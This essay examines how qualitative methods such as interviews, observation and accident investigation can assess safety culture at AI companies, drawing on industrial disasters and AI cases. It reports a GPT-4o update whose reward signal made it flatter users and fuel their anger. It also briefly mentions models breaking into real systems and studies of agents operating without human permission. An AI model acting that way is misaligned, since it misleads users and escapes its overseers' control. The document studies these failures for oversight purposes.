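In late 2004 a consultancy called Telos surveyed 1,080 staff at BP's Texas City refinery and interviewed 112. It found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. The head of the refinery accepted the findings, but when he summarised them for supervisors on 17 March 2005, he added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever". A BP vice-president later told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but had not done so because injury rates had improved.

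On 23 March, operators restarted a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. A faulty instrument showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate alarm failed. Liquid overflowed, pushed open the relief valves and shot out of a stack that BP had never connected to a flare, which would have burned the vapour safely. The vapour ignited, probably from an idling pickup truck. The explosions and fires killed 15 people working in and around temporary trailers nearby and injured 180.

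The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined BP's five US refineries. It found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety, which created a "false sense of confidence". BP had become better at preventing personal injuries, and the injury rates were useful for tracking that, but BP was wrong to draw conclusions from them about the risk of explosions.

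The vice-president's explanation is the best evidence that the injury rate affected decisions. But the case only partly fits the argument about measurability bias, because BP had also measured escapes of dangerous substances and overdue repairs. It gave these figures less weight than the injury rate and its financial targets. Cost-cutting is also a simpler explanation for some of the neglect. BP ordered cuts of 25% in 1999 and again for 2005, although the refinery's head got part of the second cut reversed. Managers who were short of money might have postponed repairs whatever the injury rate was, though a good rate made the consequences easier to overlook.

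The regulator, OSHA, also gave less attention to sites at risk of a rare disaster, because it concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. After the explosion, it found 301 violations in its most serious category at the refinery.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, some of them for advice on very personal problems.

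OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting it to produce answers that score higher. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The new signal's effect resembles Goodhart's law, because approval became a poorer guide to answer quality once OpenAI trained the model to win it.

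OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the model. The automated tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with other people's. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style.

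OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching emotional reliance on chatbots. The company weighed good figures against a few testers' unease and released the update. It later said this was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed something its measurements missed.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear to OpenAI that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company's first public statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account a few days later promised several changes:

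| What went wrong | What OpenAI promised |
|---|---|
| Good figures outweighed the testers' doubts | To block launches over bad behaviour, even if the evidence is qualitative and the figures look good |
| No launch test covered sycophancy | To add one and to improve its other behaviour tests |
| The user trial missed the problem | To improve such trials and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it |
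| OpenAI did not announce the update in advance | To announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations |

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the people who had used the model. That is easier to say in hindsight. In its account, OpenAI does not report how many earlier updates also felt slightly off to testers but turned out to be harmless. If there were many, ignoring the testers would have been a more reasonable mistake.

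OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust the figures, because a model that users like is good for business. Other warnings had come without numbers. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Such emails are weak evidence about hundreds of millions of users, but they could have prompted someone to design a test.

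OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with its promise to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. But the company's alignment tests had found the faults. The promise would be harder to keep if the test results looked good and only the people using the model were worried.

### What numbers do better

People can check a number. If a company reports that its filter stops 90% of dangerous answers, an outsider with access can repeat the test, but nobody has an agreed way to disprove a claim that the company's staff take safety seriously. A company with poor scores could exploit this by insisting that its real strengths are the ones nobody can measure.

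Numbers can also help people who bring bad news, because managers can dismiss an engineer's unease more easily than a chart. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch might have been more persuasive with the data that nobody presented. At OpenAI, a test showing that the new model flattered people twice as often as the old one would have been much harder to ignore than a feeling that something was wrong.

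A number makes enforcement easier too, as in the earlier example of a company that promised testers 30 days of access.

Even the Texas City case supports measuring the right things. The refinery completed more of its safety repairs while they counted towards bonuses. Some of those repairs may have been recorded but not done, because the Chemical Safety Board also found that staff ticked off requirements they had not met. Still, after the explosion the board called on BP to use new indicators of safety and improve its reporting of incidents.

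The industry later agreed on four tiers of process safety indicators, ranging from actual accidents to early signs of trouble. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board welcomed them but pointed out that only the top two tiers, those closest to actual accidents, had the standard rates needed to compare sites. The early signs, which would be most useful for preventing a disaster, remained the hardest to compare.

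### Numerical thresholds and safety culture

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute admits that the index may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. Yet it advises Anthropic to replace qualitative danger thresholds with quantitative ones, and tells OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

These positions are compatible because the admission is about what the index can observe, while the advice is about how a company should decide when a model is too dangerous. A company under pressure to launch can rationalize crossing a vague threshold, and a number agreed in advance makes that harder. The institute also asks for changes that don't involve numbers, such as clear authority over launch decisions at Google DeepMind.

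In practice, writing thresholds and making it safe for staff to object could still compete for a company's time. Writing a numerical threshold takes a few specialists and produces a document that reviewers can grade within weeks. Persuading staff that they can safely object to a launch may take years, and reviewers would struggle to tell whether it had worked. If only the thresholds raise its grade, a company with limited time has a reason to concentrate on them. The multitask model suggests that this would be a mistake if thresholds work only when staff report unwelcome results honestly.

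A measurement can also be precise without capturing the risk that matters. Anthropic could have set a threshold at a score of 80% on one of the quick biology tests that it found inconclusive. Everybody would have known when a model crossed it, but not how much more dangerous a model scoring 81% was than one scoring 79%.

One way to reconcile the two aims is to let judgement make a decision stricter but never more lenient. Crossing the numerical threshold would always trigger the extra safeguards, whatever executives thought of the result. Staff could also stop a model that had passed every test if they had serious concerns about it, as OpenAI promised to allow after April 2025. This would cause some unnecessary delays, because testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a harmless model.

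## Interviews, observation and investigation as ways to assess what metrics miss

The consultants who interviewed staff at the Texas City refinery found a fear of disaster that the injury rate had not reflected. They were doing qualitative assessment, which is systematic judgement based on interviews, observation, documents or case investigation. Assessors make it systematic by deciding in advance whom to question, what to look at and what evidence would change their minds. Nuclear power, aviation and health care have procedures for such assessments that AI companies could adapt.

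### Interviews at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant

In March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaks from cracked tubes had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against a release of radiation. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

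One warning sign came in 1999, when workers had to clean the plant's air coolers nine times after several years in which the coolers had needed no cleaning. The operator, FirstEnergy, thought a reddish-brown discolouration came from corrosion in the coolers themselves. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy later said that the various problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised". FirstEnergy's figures could not show why nobody had put them together.

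Before restarting the Davis-Besse reactor, FirstEnergy hired the consultants Performance, Safety, and Health Associates to evaluate the plant's safety culture. Their *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) drew on interviews of about an hour each with 88 people, observations of more than 50 meetings and other activities, and survey answers from 661 of the 830 staff.

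The consultants found policies that gave safety a clear and high priority, but they concluded that five characteristics of a good safety culture, including clear accountability and learning from experience, were "not yet clearly evident". The interviews showed that many people, including some at the top of the company, did not distinguish a safety culture from the freedom to report problems without retaliation. Someone who confused the two could honestly answer in a survey that the safety culture was good, and mean only that they felt free to report problems.

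At this stage, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked the work of FirstEnergy and the consultants rather than assessing the culture themselves. They did this partly by interviewing 39 randomly chosen workers and 20 supervisors and managers. The NRC criticised the consultants for letting FirstEnergy choose the interviewees, but thought this had not distorted the findings, because the consultants' other methods gave similar results (NRC, 2004). The consultants had also been unable to arrange eight interviews they requested, six of them in operations, the department that runs the reactor.

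FirstEnergy's managers had been rating the culture too, and at first they took a simple average of the ratings. The inspectors objected that averaging could hide serious problems among minor ones and lead to a wrong recommendation to restart. For example, if 20 of the plant's 21 departments scored four out of four and the reactor's operators scored one, the average would still be about 3.9. FirstEnergy switched to a qualitative evaluation of each area.

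NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004 but ordered another independent assessment that year (NRC, 2005). NRC was not satisfied that FirstEnergy had fixed the organisational problems until 2009, after reviewing 20 assessments by outside organisations.

### How to run the interviews

NRC also has a procedure for assessing a plant's culture itself, which it last revised in April 2025. An AI assessor could follow the same main steps:

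1. Randomly choose about 20% of the workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the problem, and about 10% in the other main groups. Interview every department head and the managers above them.
2. Send at least two assessors to each group to collect evidence independently, and study each aspect of the culture with at least two methods.
3. Ask for examples as well as opinions. One of NRC's sample questions is whether the person has used their authority to stop work in the past year and, if so, how colleagues and managers reacted.
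4. Check each account against other sources. NRC does not let assessors rely on one interviewee's uncorroborated statement.
5. Report which departments and levels of management have weaknesses, as far as possible without identifying individuals.

Focus groups take less time per person than individual interviews, and participants can prompt each other's memories. NRC's sessions last 90 to 120 minutes, and assessors ask any managers who join a workers' group to leave. But a few people can dominate a group, and others may feel pressure to agree. NRC rules out focus groups for sensitive topics and for participants who worry about confidentiality. An assessor could use a focus group to learn how an AI company's engineers understand a launch rule, but should ask about retaliation in private.

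Private interviews depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, and interviewers can't fully guarantee confidentiality. If only one researcher ran a particular test, her colleagues will recognise her account of it even without her name. NRC warns participants about this.

Interviewing 10% of the staff at an AI company with 5,000 employees would mean 500 conversations. An assessor interested only in release decisions could focus on the people who test, approve and sell models.

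### Six health organisations under the same policies

Interviews can also help explain why a policy works in one place and fails in another. After a public inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, the government introduced policies to make England's National Health Service more open about its mistakes. In *Building a culture of openness across the healthcare system*, Martin, Chew and colleagues examined how six organisations applied these policies. They interviewed 70 staff and 18 patients and relatives at three acute hospital trusts, two mental health and community trusts, and an ambulance service.

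One policy created Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, whom staff can approach with concerns. Some organisations gave their Guardians much less protected time and support than others did. Guardians without support found it harder to promote openness and to look for places where staff were keeping quiet. A scorecard that recorded only whether an organisation had a Guardian would not have shown these differences.

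All six organisations also had areas that seemed resistant to openness. Some of these were "fiefdoms", where a dominant person encouraged sycophancy, punished dissent and silenced concerns. Average survey results for a whole hospital could easily hide one such department.

In a separate survey, senior leaders were largely positive about speaking up in their own organisations, while other evidence was less positive. The survey had a low response rate, so the leaders who replied may have been unusual, but the contrast is a good reason to interview junior staff as well as executives.

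The interviews also cast doubt on some obvious measures. Many concerns that staff took to Guardians were not clearly about safety or quality of care, so the number of concerns is a poor measure of danger. Another policy required organisations to tell patients and families when care went wrong. Some senior staff worried that its rules on timing and format ensured that these conversations took place but made them less sensitive, so a hospital could comply fully and still leave families angry.

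The study included about 12 staff interviews per organisation, which could show that fiefdoms existed but not how many people worked in them. Participants thought the policies suited acute hospitals best, so some of the differences between organisations probably came from the kind of care they provided. A study of AI companies under the EU's Code of Practice would have similar difficulty comparing a large laboratory with a small one.

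### Observing ordinary flights

People may describe the official procedure in an interview because they no longer notice their own shortcuts. Airlines can check what crews actually do with a line operations safety audit, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) traces the method to 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used their teamwork training on real flights. Delta and the University of Texas collected more than 450 observations within three months.

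Klinect and colleagues and FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), a guide from the US aviation regulator, describe much the same procedure:

1. Managers and pilots' representatives jointly promise that the observations will be confidential and that nobody will face discipline because of them.
2. The airline trains the observers, most of whom are its own pilots, and adds a few from outside.
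3. Observers join at least 50 flights for each of the airline's fleets. Any crew can refuse.
4. Observers record the problems the crew encountered, the errors it made and how it dealt with both, without noting names, dates or flight numbers.
5. A small group checks the records for mistakes, and analysts look for patterns.
6. The airline tells its pilots the results and what it plans to change, then repeats the audit after about three years.

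Observers who watch flight crews see things that other sources miss. Flight recorders capture what the aircraft did, and pilots' reports cover only events they choose to disclose. Observers also see crews handle problems well and take shortcuts that they avoid during formal performance checks. In an FAA example, if 5% of crews get a required callout wrong during landing, the problem may lie with those crews, but if half of them do, the procedure is probably at fault.

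Continental Airlines ran audits in 1996 and 2000 and changed its training in between. Its manager of human factors training reported a 70% reduction in approaches that failed to meet the airline's standards. The figure comes from the airline and has no comparison group, so other changes during those four years could explain part of the reduction.

The greatest risk to an audit is that crews behave unusually well in front of the observer, which the FAA calls "angel" performance, so the promise about discipline matters a great deal. Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot disciplined because of an observation in more than 2,200 audited flights. They developed the method and help run a company that sells support for it, so they have an interest in its reputation. The FAA also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before an audit, because pilots will be too sensitive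 to observation to behave normally.

Observation works better for common habits than for rare events. If crews make an error on 5% of flights, observers who watch 50 flights have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. If crews make it on one flight in 1,000, the chance is 5%.

How often events occur also limits what an assessor could observe at an AI company. A developer that launches a major model every three months makes only four launch decisions a year, but its staff might meet every week to review failed tests or flagged accounts. When observation is the main method, the NRC recommends watching at least 25 activities in a week, using a checklist of no more than 15 items. The items could include whether anyone challenged the leader's assumptions and whether a manager answered a junior colleague's concern without becoming defensive. Staff could still save a difficult discussion for a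 private chat, so the assessor would need to compare the meetings with interviews and messages.

### Ethnography in an AI laboratory

An ethnographer spends weeks or months with a group to learn how its members work and what they take for granted. Wu's *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024) is based on such a study, done from October to December 2023 at a laboratory that was building a system to transcribe and summarise international conferences. The laboratory belonged to a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats.

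Wu made two trips to the laboratory in Belgrade and joined other meetings online. She took notes, followed parts of the project as they developed, looked at code and other technical material, and interviewed staff to check her interpretations. She argues that documents written after a project usually omit which alternatives developers rejected and why, while an ethnographer who was present can record both. At a frontier AI company, this approach could reveal how a team came to treat a certain test failure as normal, months before anyone wrote a launch report.

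Wu proposes "ethnographic audit trails", in which someone would keep this kind of record throughout a model's development. Her small study shows that the method is possible in an AI laboratory. However, she selected three episodes to support her argument that developers' values shape AI systems, and another observer might have chosen different ones. The foundation also had much less to hide from competitors than OpenAI or Anthropic. An ethnographer at one of those companies would probably have to let it review the text for secrets, and could come to sympathise with the staff after months among them.

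### The Columbia investigation

Investigators can reconstruct rare failures that observers may never see. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing and made a hole that let in superheated air during the return to Earth.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) took nearly seven months to produce. The board had 13 members and a staff of more than 120, with help from about 400 NASA engineers. Investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. They also heard off-the-record statements from many people connected with the shuttle programme, because some were unlikely to speak frankly in public.

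The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the physical cause of the shuttle accident, and concluded that management practices "were as much a cause of the accident as the foam". An investigation limited to the hardware could have identified only the foam. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the board's report, found that this "did not reflect reality". Safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had tools for a fuller assessment.

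NASA set up the Columbia Accident Investigation Board within two hours of losing the shuttle's signal because it had already written the procedure for doing so, after the Challenger disaster. AI companies and governments could likewise agree in advance who will investigate a serious accident and which records the company must preserve. Without such an agreement, an investigator might arrive months later and find that the company has deleted the logs or retired the model.

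A good investigation does not guarantee change. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found echoes of Challenger in an accident 17 years later, and it predicted that its own recommendations would be "internally resisted". Off-the-record evidence is also limited, because readers cannot check it.

Investigators can study near misses the same way, before anyone dies. Kroll and colleagues argue that people usually knew about the risks behind major disasters but did not act on them, and they recommend critical self-evaluation after near misses. After an AI near miss, investigators would first preserve the model version, its instructions and the logs. They would then find out what went wrong, who had known about the weakness, and whether a safeguard or luck had prevented the harm. If it was luck, the company should treat the near miss almost as seriously as an accident.

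### Tracing a single decision

Investigators can also study one decision without waiting for an accident. The Columbia report includes a 34-page account of decisions during the flight, including failed attempts to obtain images of the shuttle, according to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. AIChE's *Self evaluation tool* notes that some people had raised serious concerns about the damage within a day of the launch. The board therefore had to find out what happened to those concerns as well as what the engineers knew.

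In what the NRC calls an event follow-up study, one or two assessors choose an event, such as a disciplinary case or a disputed technical decision, and reconstruct it from interviews, documents and, if possible, direct observation. They can compare people's memories with what those people wrote at the time. The NRC warns that later events can distort memories and that the results apply only to the case studied.

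A trace should also examine the evidence behind a decision. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in key ways that Boeing did not tell pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Minutes of a meeting about the subsystem's good record might have looked reassuring, but an assessor would have had to ask whether the record came from the same system. Assessors should ask the same question when AI companies rely on results from an earlier version of a model, as they sometimes do.

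### Does an objection reach the person who decides?

Suppose company E says that any employee can object to a release and that every serious objection reaches the chief executive, who makes the final decision. An assessor can test this by tracing six releases from the past 18 months. She asks for a complete list, including cancelled releases, and chooses the two biggest launches, one delayed launch, one minor update picked at random, and one model that only staff could use. The sixth, a launch after which a customer found a serious fault, could reveal concerns that never became formal objections.

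She starts with the people who tested each model and works upwards:

| Whom to interview | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Testers and engineers, including some who have left | What worried them, whom they told and when |
| Outside testers | What they reported and whether anyone replied |
| The testers' managers | What they passed on, changed or settled themselves |
| The person who wrote the launch summary | Which concerns it included and who asked for edits |
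| Product managers | How firm the launch date was and what a delay would have cost |
| The chief executive | Which objections she knew about before she decided |

The assessor should ask the chief executive what she remembers before showing her any documents. Otherwise she may believe she remembers an objection that she has just read for the first time.

For each release, the assessor requests:

- the original test results and every later edit
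- all drafts of the launch summary
- messages and bug reports about the disputed problem
- minutes and attendance lists for the launch meetings
- the signed approval, with its date and time
- the log of staff concerns
- the bonus rules for the managers involved

An investigator might find that on Monday a tester recorded dangerous chemistry instructions in three of 40 attempts and recommended a two-week delay. On Tuesday the tester's manager wrote in the launch summary that "some chemistry risk remains" but left out the recommendation. The chief executive, who approved the launch on Wednesday, could truthfully say that she had known about the chemistry risk and that nobody had asked her for a delay.

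There may be an innocent explanation. The manager might have rerun the test that evening and found that a faulty setting had caused all three failures. If so, there should be a record of the second test, and the tester should know about it.

The assessor decides before the interviews what would count against company E's account:

- The chief executive learned of a serious objection only after she had approved the release.
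- The summary left out the objection, its evidence or the action it recommended, without a good technical reason.
- Someone pressed an employee to withdraw or soften an objection because of the launch date.
- Staff knew about the fault that the customer later found, but kept quiet because they were afraid or expected no response.
- The company cannot produce records that it says it keeps.

If the chief executive heard an objection in full and overruled it, that would be evidence about the safety staff's authority, but it would not contradict the company's account. Six releases without any objections would not confirm the account either, because the assessor would not have seen an objection pass through the company.

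She might write up the finding like this:

> Company E states that every serious objection reaches the chief executive before a release. We traced six releases and found serious objections to three. The objections to two of these reached her in full. For the third, the launch summary mentioned the risk but omitted the test result and the recommendation to delay. Documents from the time and two separate interviews support this. The manager said he considered the recommendation excessive. We found no record of a repeat test. The company's statement is therefore incorrect for at least one release, but we cannot estimate how often objections fail to reach her in full.

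A single counterexample disproves a claim about "every" objection, but six hand-picked cases cannot show how often objections fail to arrive intact. Even if six randomly selected objections had all arrived intact, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 39% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

Before publishing, the assessor should let interviewees point out details that could identify them. She should also print the company's reply, correct any factual errors, and list the records she did not receive.

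### Which method to use

The choice of method depends on the determinant, and every method leaves something hidden.

| Omitted determinant | Suitable method | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | Private interviews, with observation of routine meetings | The views of people who refuse to talk |
| Authority to stop a release | Tracing releases that went ahead as well as those that did not | Objections that nobody voiced |
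| Time between a warning and a decision | Tracing dated records | Warnings given only in conversation |
| Staff, computing power and time for safety work | Interviews with safety teams, checked against budgets and schedules | Faults that a longer test would have found |
| Gap between policy and practice | Observation, or ethnography where habits are hard to describe | Practices in teams that the assessor did not visit |
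| Risks from staff using a model before release | Investigation of near misses | Events that no monitor recorded |
| Deployment context | Observation of people using the system at work or at home | Rare failures |
| Long-term effects on users | Repeated interviews with the same users | Whether the AI system caused the changes |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | Private interviews away from the workplace | Conditions at contractors nobody has identified |

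Some determinants still need counting. Interviews cannot establish what share of unsafe answers a filter stops, although an investigation might explain why the filter missed a particular one.

### What AI companies have tried

The study of AI ethics workers described earlier and the ten interviews about social impact reporting both produced candid accounts of commercial pressure from people who work in AI. But neither study assessed one company using a planned sample from every department and access to internal records.

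Wu describes an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca in which an outside auditor turned the company's published AI ethics principles into checkable statements, then tested those statements through interviews and company documents. AstraZeneca uses AI but is not a frontier developer, and the audit measured it against principles it had chosen itself.

AI companies have investigated some of their own failures, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic GPT-4o update and Anthropic did after its models broke into real systems. OpenAI's account was unusually useful because it covered the launch decision as well as the model. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and readers could not compare its account with the testers' original comments. No independent board appears to have investigated an AI company with access close to what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had.

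Audits of ordinary work, modelled on those in aviation, also remain a proposal for AI companies. The nearest equivalent is Apollo Research's plan to place outside evaluators inside companies, though they would mainly test models. Wu's ethnographic audit trails are a proposal too, and no leading developer appears to have published a study of that kind.

Decision tracing would probably be the easiest method to start with, because developers should already have dated test results and launch approvals. OpenAI could begin with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled, and GPT-6 Astra, which it released after a delay. The assessor would also need to include some launches that went ahead on time.

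## How far qualitative findings can be trusted and used in decisions

The assessor who traced six releases at company E found that a recommendation to delay one of them never reached the chief executive. A manager who disliked this finding could say that the assessor's witnesses had grudges, that another assessor would have read the same emails differently, or that six releases are too few to prove anything. These objections are sometimes right, so an assessor needs to plan for them before the first interview.

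### Whether staff tell the truth

Employees may tell an assessor what their managers want to hear, particularly if the managers chose them for the interview. Others exaggerate problems because they dislike the company. Confidentiality reduces both distortions, but assessors should also compare what people say with records that weren't made for the assessment, such as dated test results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Using benchmark scores and other internal records, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving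 its models about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run. But an assessor with only the polls could have badly overestimated the company's progress.

Sources also have to be independent. If three engineers at company E describe a suppressed warning, but all heard about it from the same colleague, the assessor has one source. An email the colleague sent at the time would be a second piece of evidence, and the manager's own notes would be better still.

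A conclusion can still be justified when one source of evidence for it is weak, if other sources support it. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion.

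### Measuring agreement between assessors

Two careful people can read the same interview and disagree about what it shows. Researchers measure this disagreement by having two people classify the same passages separately. Suppose two assessors each read 50 passages from interviews at company E and mark those in which a manager discouraged an objection. They agree on 40 passages, or 80%. But two people who each marked half the passages at random would agree on about 25, so 80% overstates how well the assessors did.

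Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (total − chance agreement) = (40 − 25) ÷ (50 − 25) = 0.6

The assessors' kappa was 0.6, meaning they achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. One common rule of thumb puts 0.6 on the border between moderate and substantial agreement. With only 50 passages, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

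A kappa of 0.6 is high enough to support a statement that managers at company E often discourage objections, but too low to justify disciplining a manager over one passage, because the readers disagreed on ten of the 50 passages.

The percentage of agreement can be very misleading when problems are rare. A second pair of assessors might also agree on 40 of 50 passages:

| | First pair | Second pair |
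|---|---|---|
| Passages each assessor marks | 25 | 5 |
| Passages both mark | 20 | 0 |
| Passages neither marks | 20 | 40 |
| Total agreement | 40 | 40 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25 | 41 |
| Kappa | 0.6 | −0.11 |

The second pair of assessors never identified the same problem. They agreed only on passages that both judged harmless, and their kappa is slightly below zero, which means they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. A company could still truthfully report "80% agreement between assessors" for either pair.

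Vague instructions cause many disagreements between assessors. One might think that a manager who asks "Are you sure?" is discouraging an objection, while the other thinks she is doing her job. The assessors can write a rule for such cases, try it on a few practice passages and then classify the rest separately. They should report the kappa calculated before they discuss their differences, since discussion will make them agree more.

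Writing the criteria beforehand prevents assessors from being stricter with a company they already distrust. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring safety frameworks involved subjective judgement, but they applied the same written criteria to every company and supported their scores with quotations. A company that thinks a score is unfair can point to the sentence it believes was misread.

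High agreement between raters does not make a finding correct. Two former engineers might both regard a tense meeting as normal because every company they worked for had meetings like it. Pairing an engineer with someone from aviation or health care would probably lower agreement (kappa) at first, but could expose an assumption the engineers shared.

### Small samples and contrary evidence

METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic. If an assessor chose fifteen employees at random, and a fifth of the staff knew about a certain problem, there would be a 96% chance that at least one interviewee knew about it. If only 2% of the staff knew, the chance would be 26%. A few interviews can therefore reveal a common problem, but they can easily miss one that only a small team would notice. Assessors partly solve this by interviewing the people most likely to know, although they can't then use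 the share of interviewees who mention a problem to estimate how many people know about it across the company.

Assessors can also mislead themselves by collecting only evidence that fits their first impression. An assessor who suspects that company E ignores its testers should look for launches that testers delayed. She could ask each interviewee to name a well-informed colleague who would disagree, and interview that colleague.

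METR published some evidence against its headline figure. The estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations. The analysis of Anthropic's models alone may have understated their earlier abilities, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

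### Companies that choose whom to admit

A company can refuse an assessment, limit it or end it early. If ten companies invited assessors and the three with the worst results withdrew, the public would read seven fairly good reports and get too favorable an impression of the industry.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The companies shared their most capable internal models and had no right to approve the final publication, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also omitted some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible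 nor particularly relevant. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected some of its decisions.

An assessor can limit this problem by announcing the participants and the questions at the start. A company could still withdraw, but people would notice. A company that never wanted an assessment would take part only if the law or its customers required it.

### Comparing one company with another

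Findings from interviews at two companies are rarely comparable. One assessor may write that staff at company A "hesitate to object", while another writes that company B has "a few difficult managers". Assessors can make comparison easier by asking some of the same questions at every company. For instance, they could establish whether the last three serious objections reached the person who approved the release, and attach the evidence.

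This would make some findings comparable without reducing each company to a single score. The remaining findings might still be useful to the company itself, since a board can remove a manager who suppresses warnings without knowing how a competitor is doing. Assessors may also avoid comparisons for diplomatic reasons. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies in its pilot, which probably made it easier for them to take part but made the results less useful to customers.

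### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when leaking fuel touched a very hot pipe, a danger that had existed in the design for decades.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the 2009 Nimrod Review, concluded that this work had been the best chance to discover the design fault. Instead, the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe and treated the safety case as form-filling.

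BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task. The defence company QinetiQ was supposed to provide independent advice, but the review found that it had endorsed BAE's work without reading the reports.

AI companies could repeat this mistake, because OpenAI now wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue some kinds of training. A team that has already decided to train the model will be tempted to write the argument to justify that decision. A reviewer might find it hard to object to a 200-page document with every box filled in, even if several answers only promise further work.

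Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to look for danger. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand. An assessor could also pick a few important claims and check them directly. If one claim is that a monitor would catch a model tampering with its own training, the assessor could ask to see it catch a simulated attempt. The first page could list the unresolved hazards, so that nobody could approve the document without seeing them.

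In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that AI companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She says outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence. If she is right, auditing those claims now could create a lot of paperwork about statements that mean very little. But some claims about an organisation are already precise enough to check, including company E's promise that every serious objection reaches the chief executive.

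### A proposal for auditing AI companies

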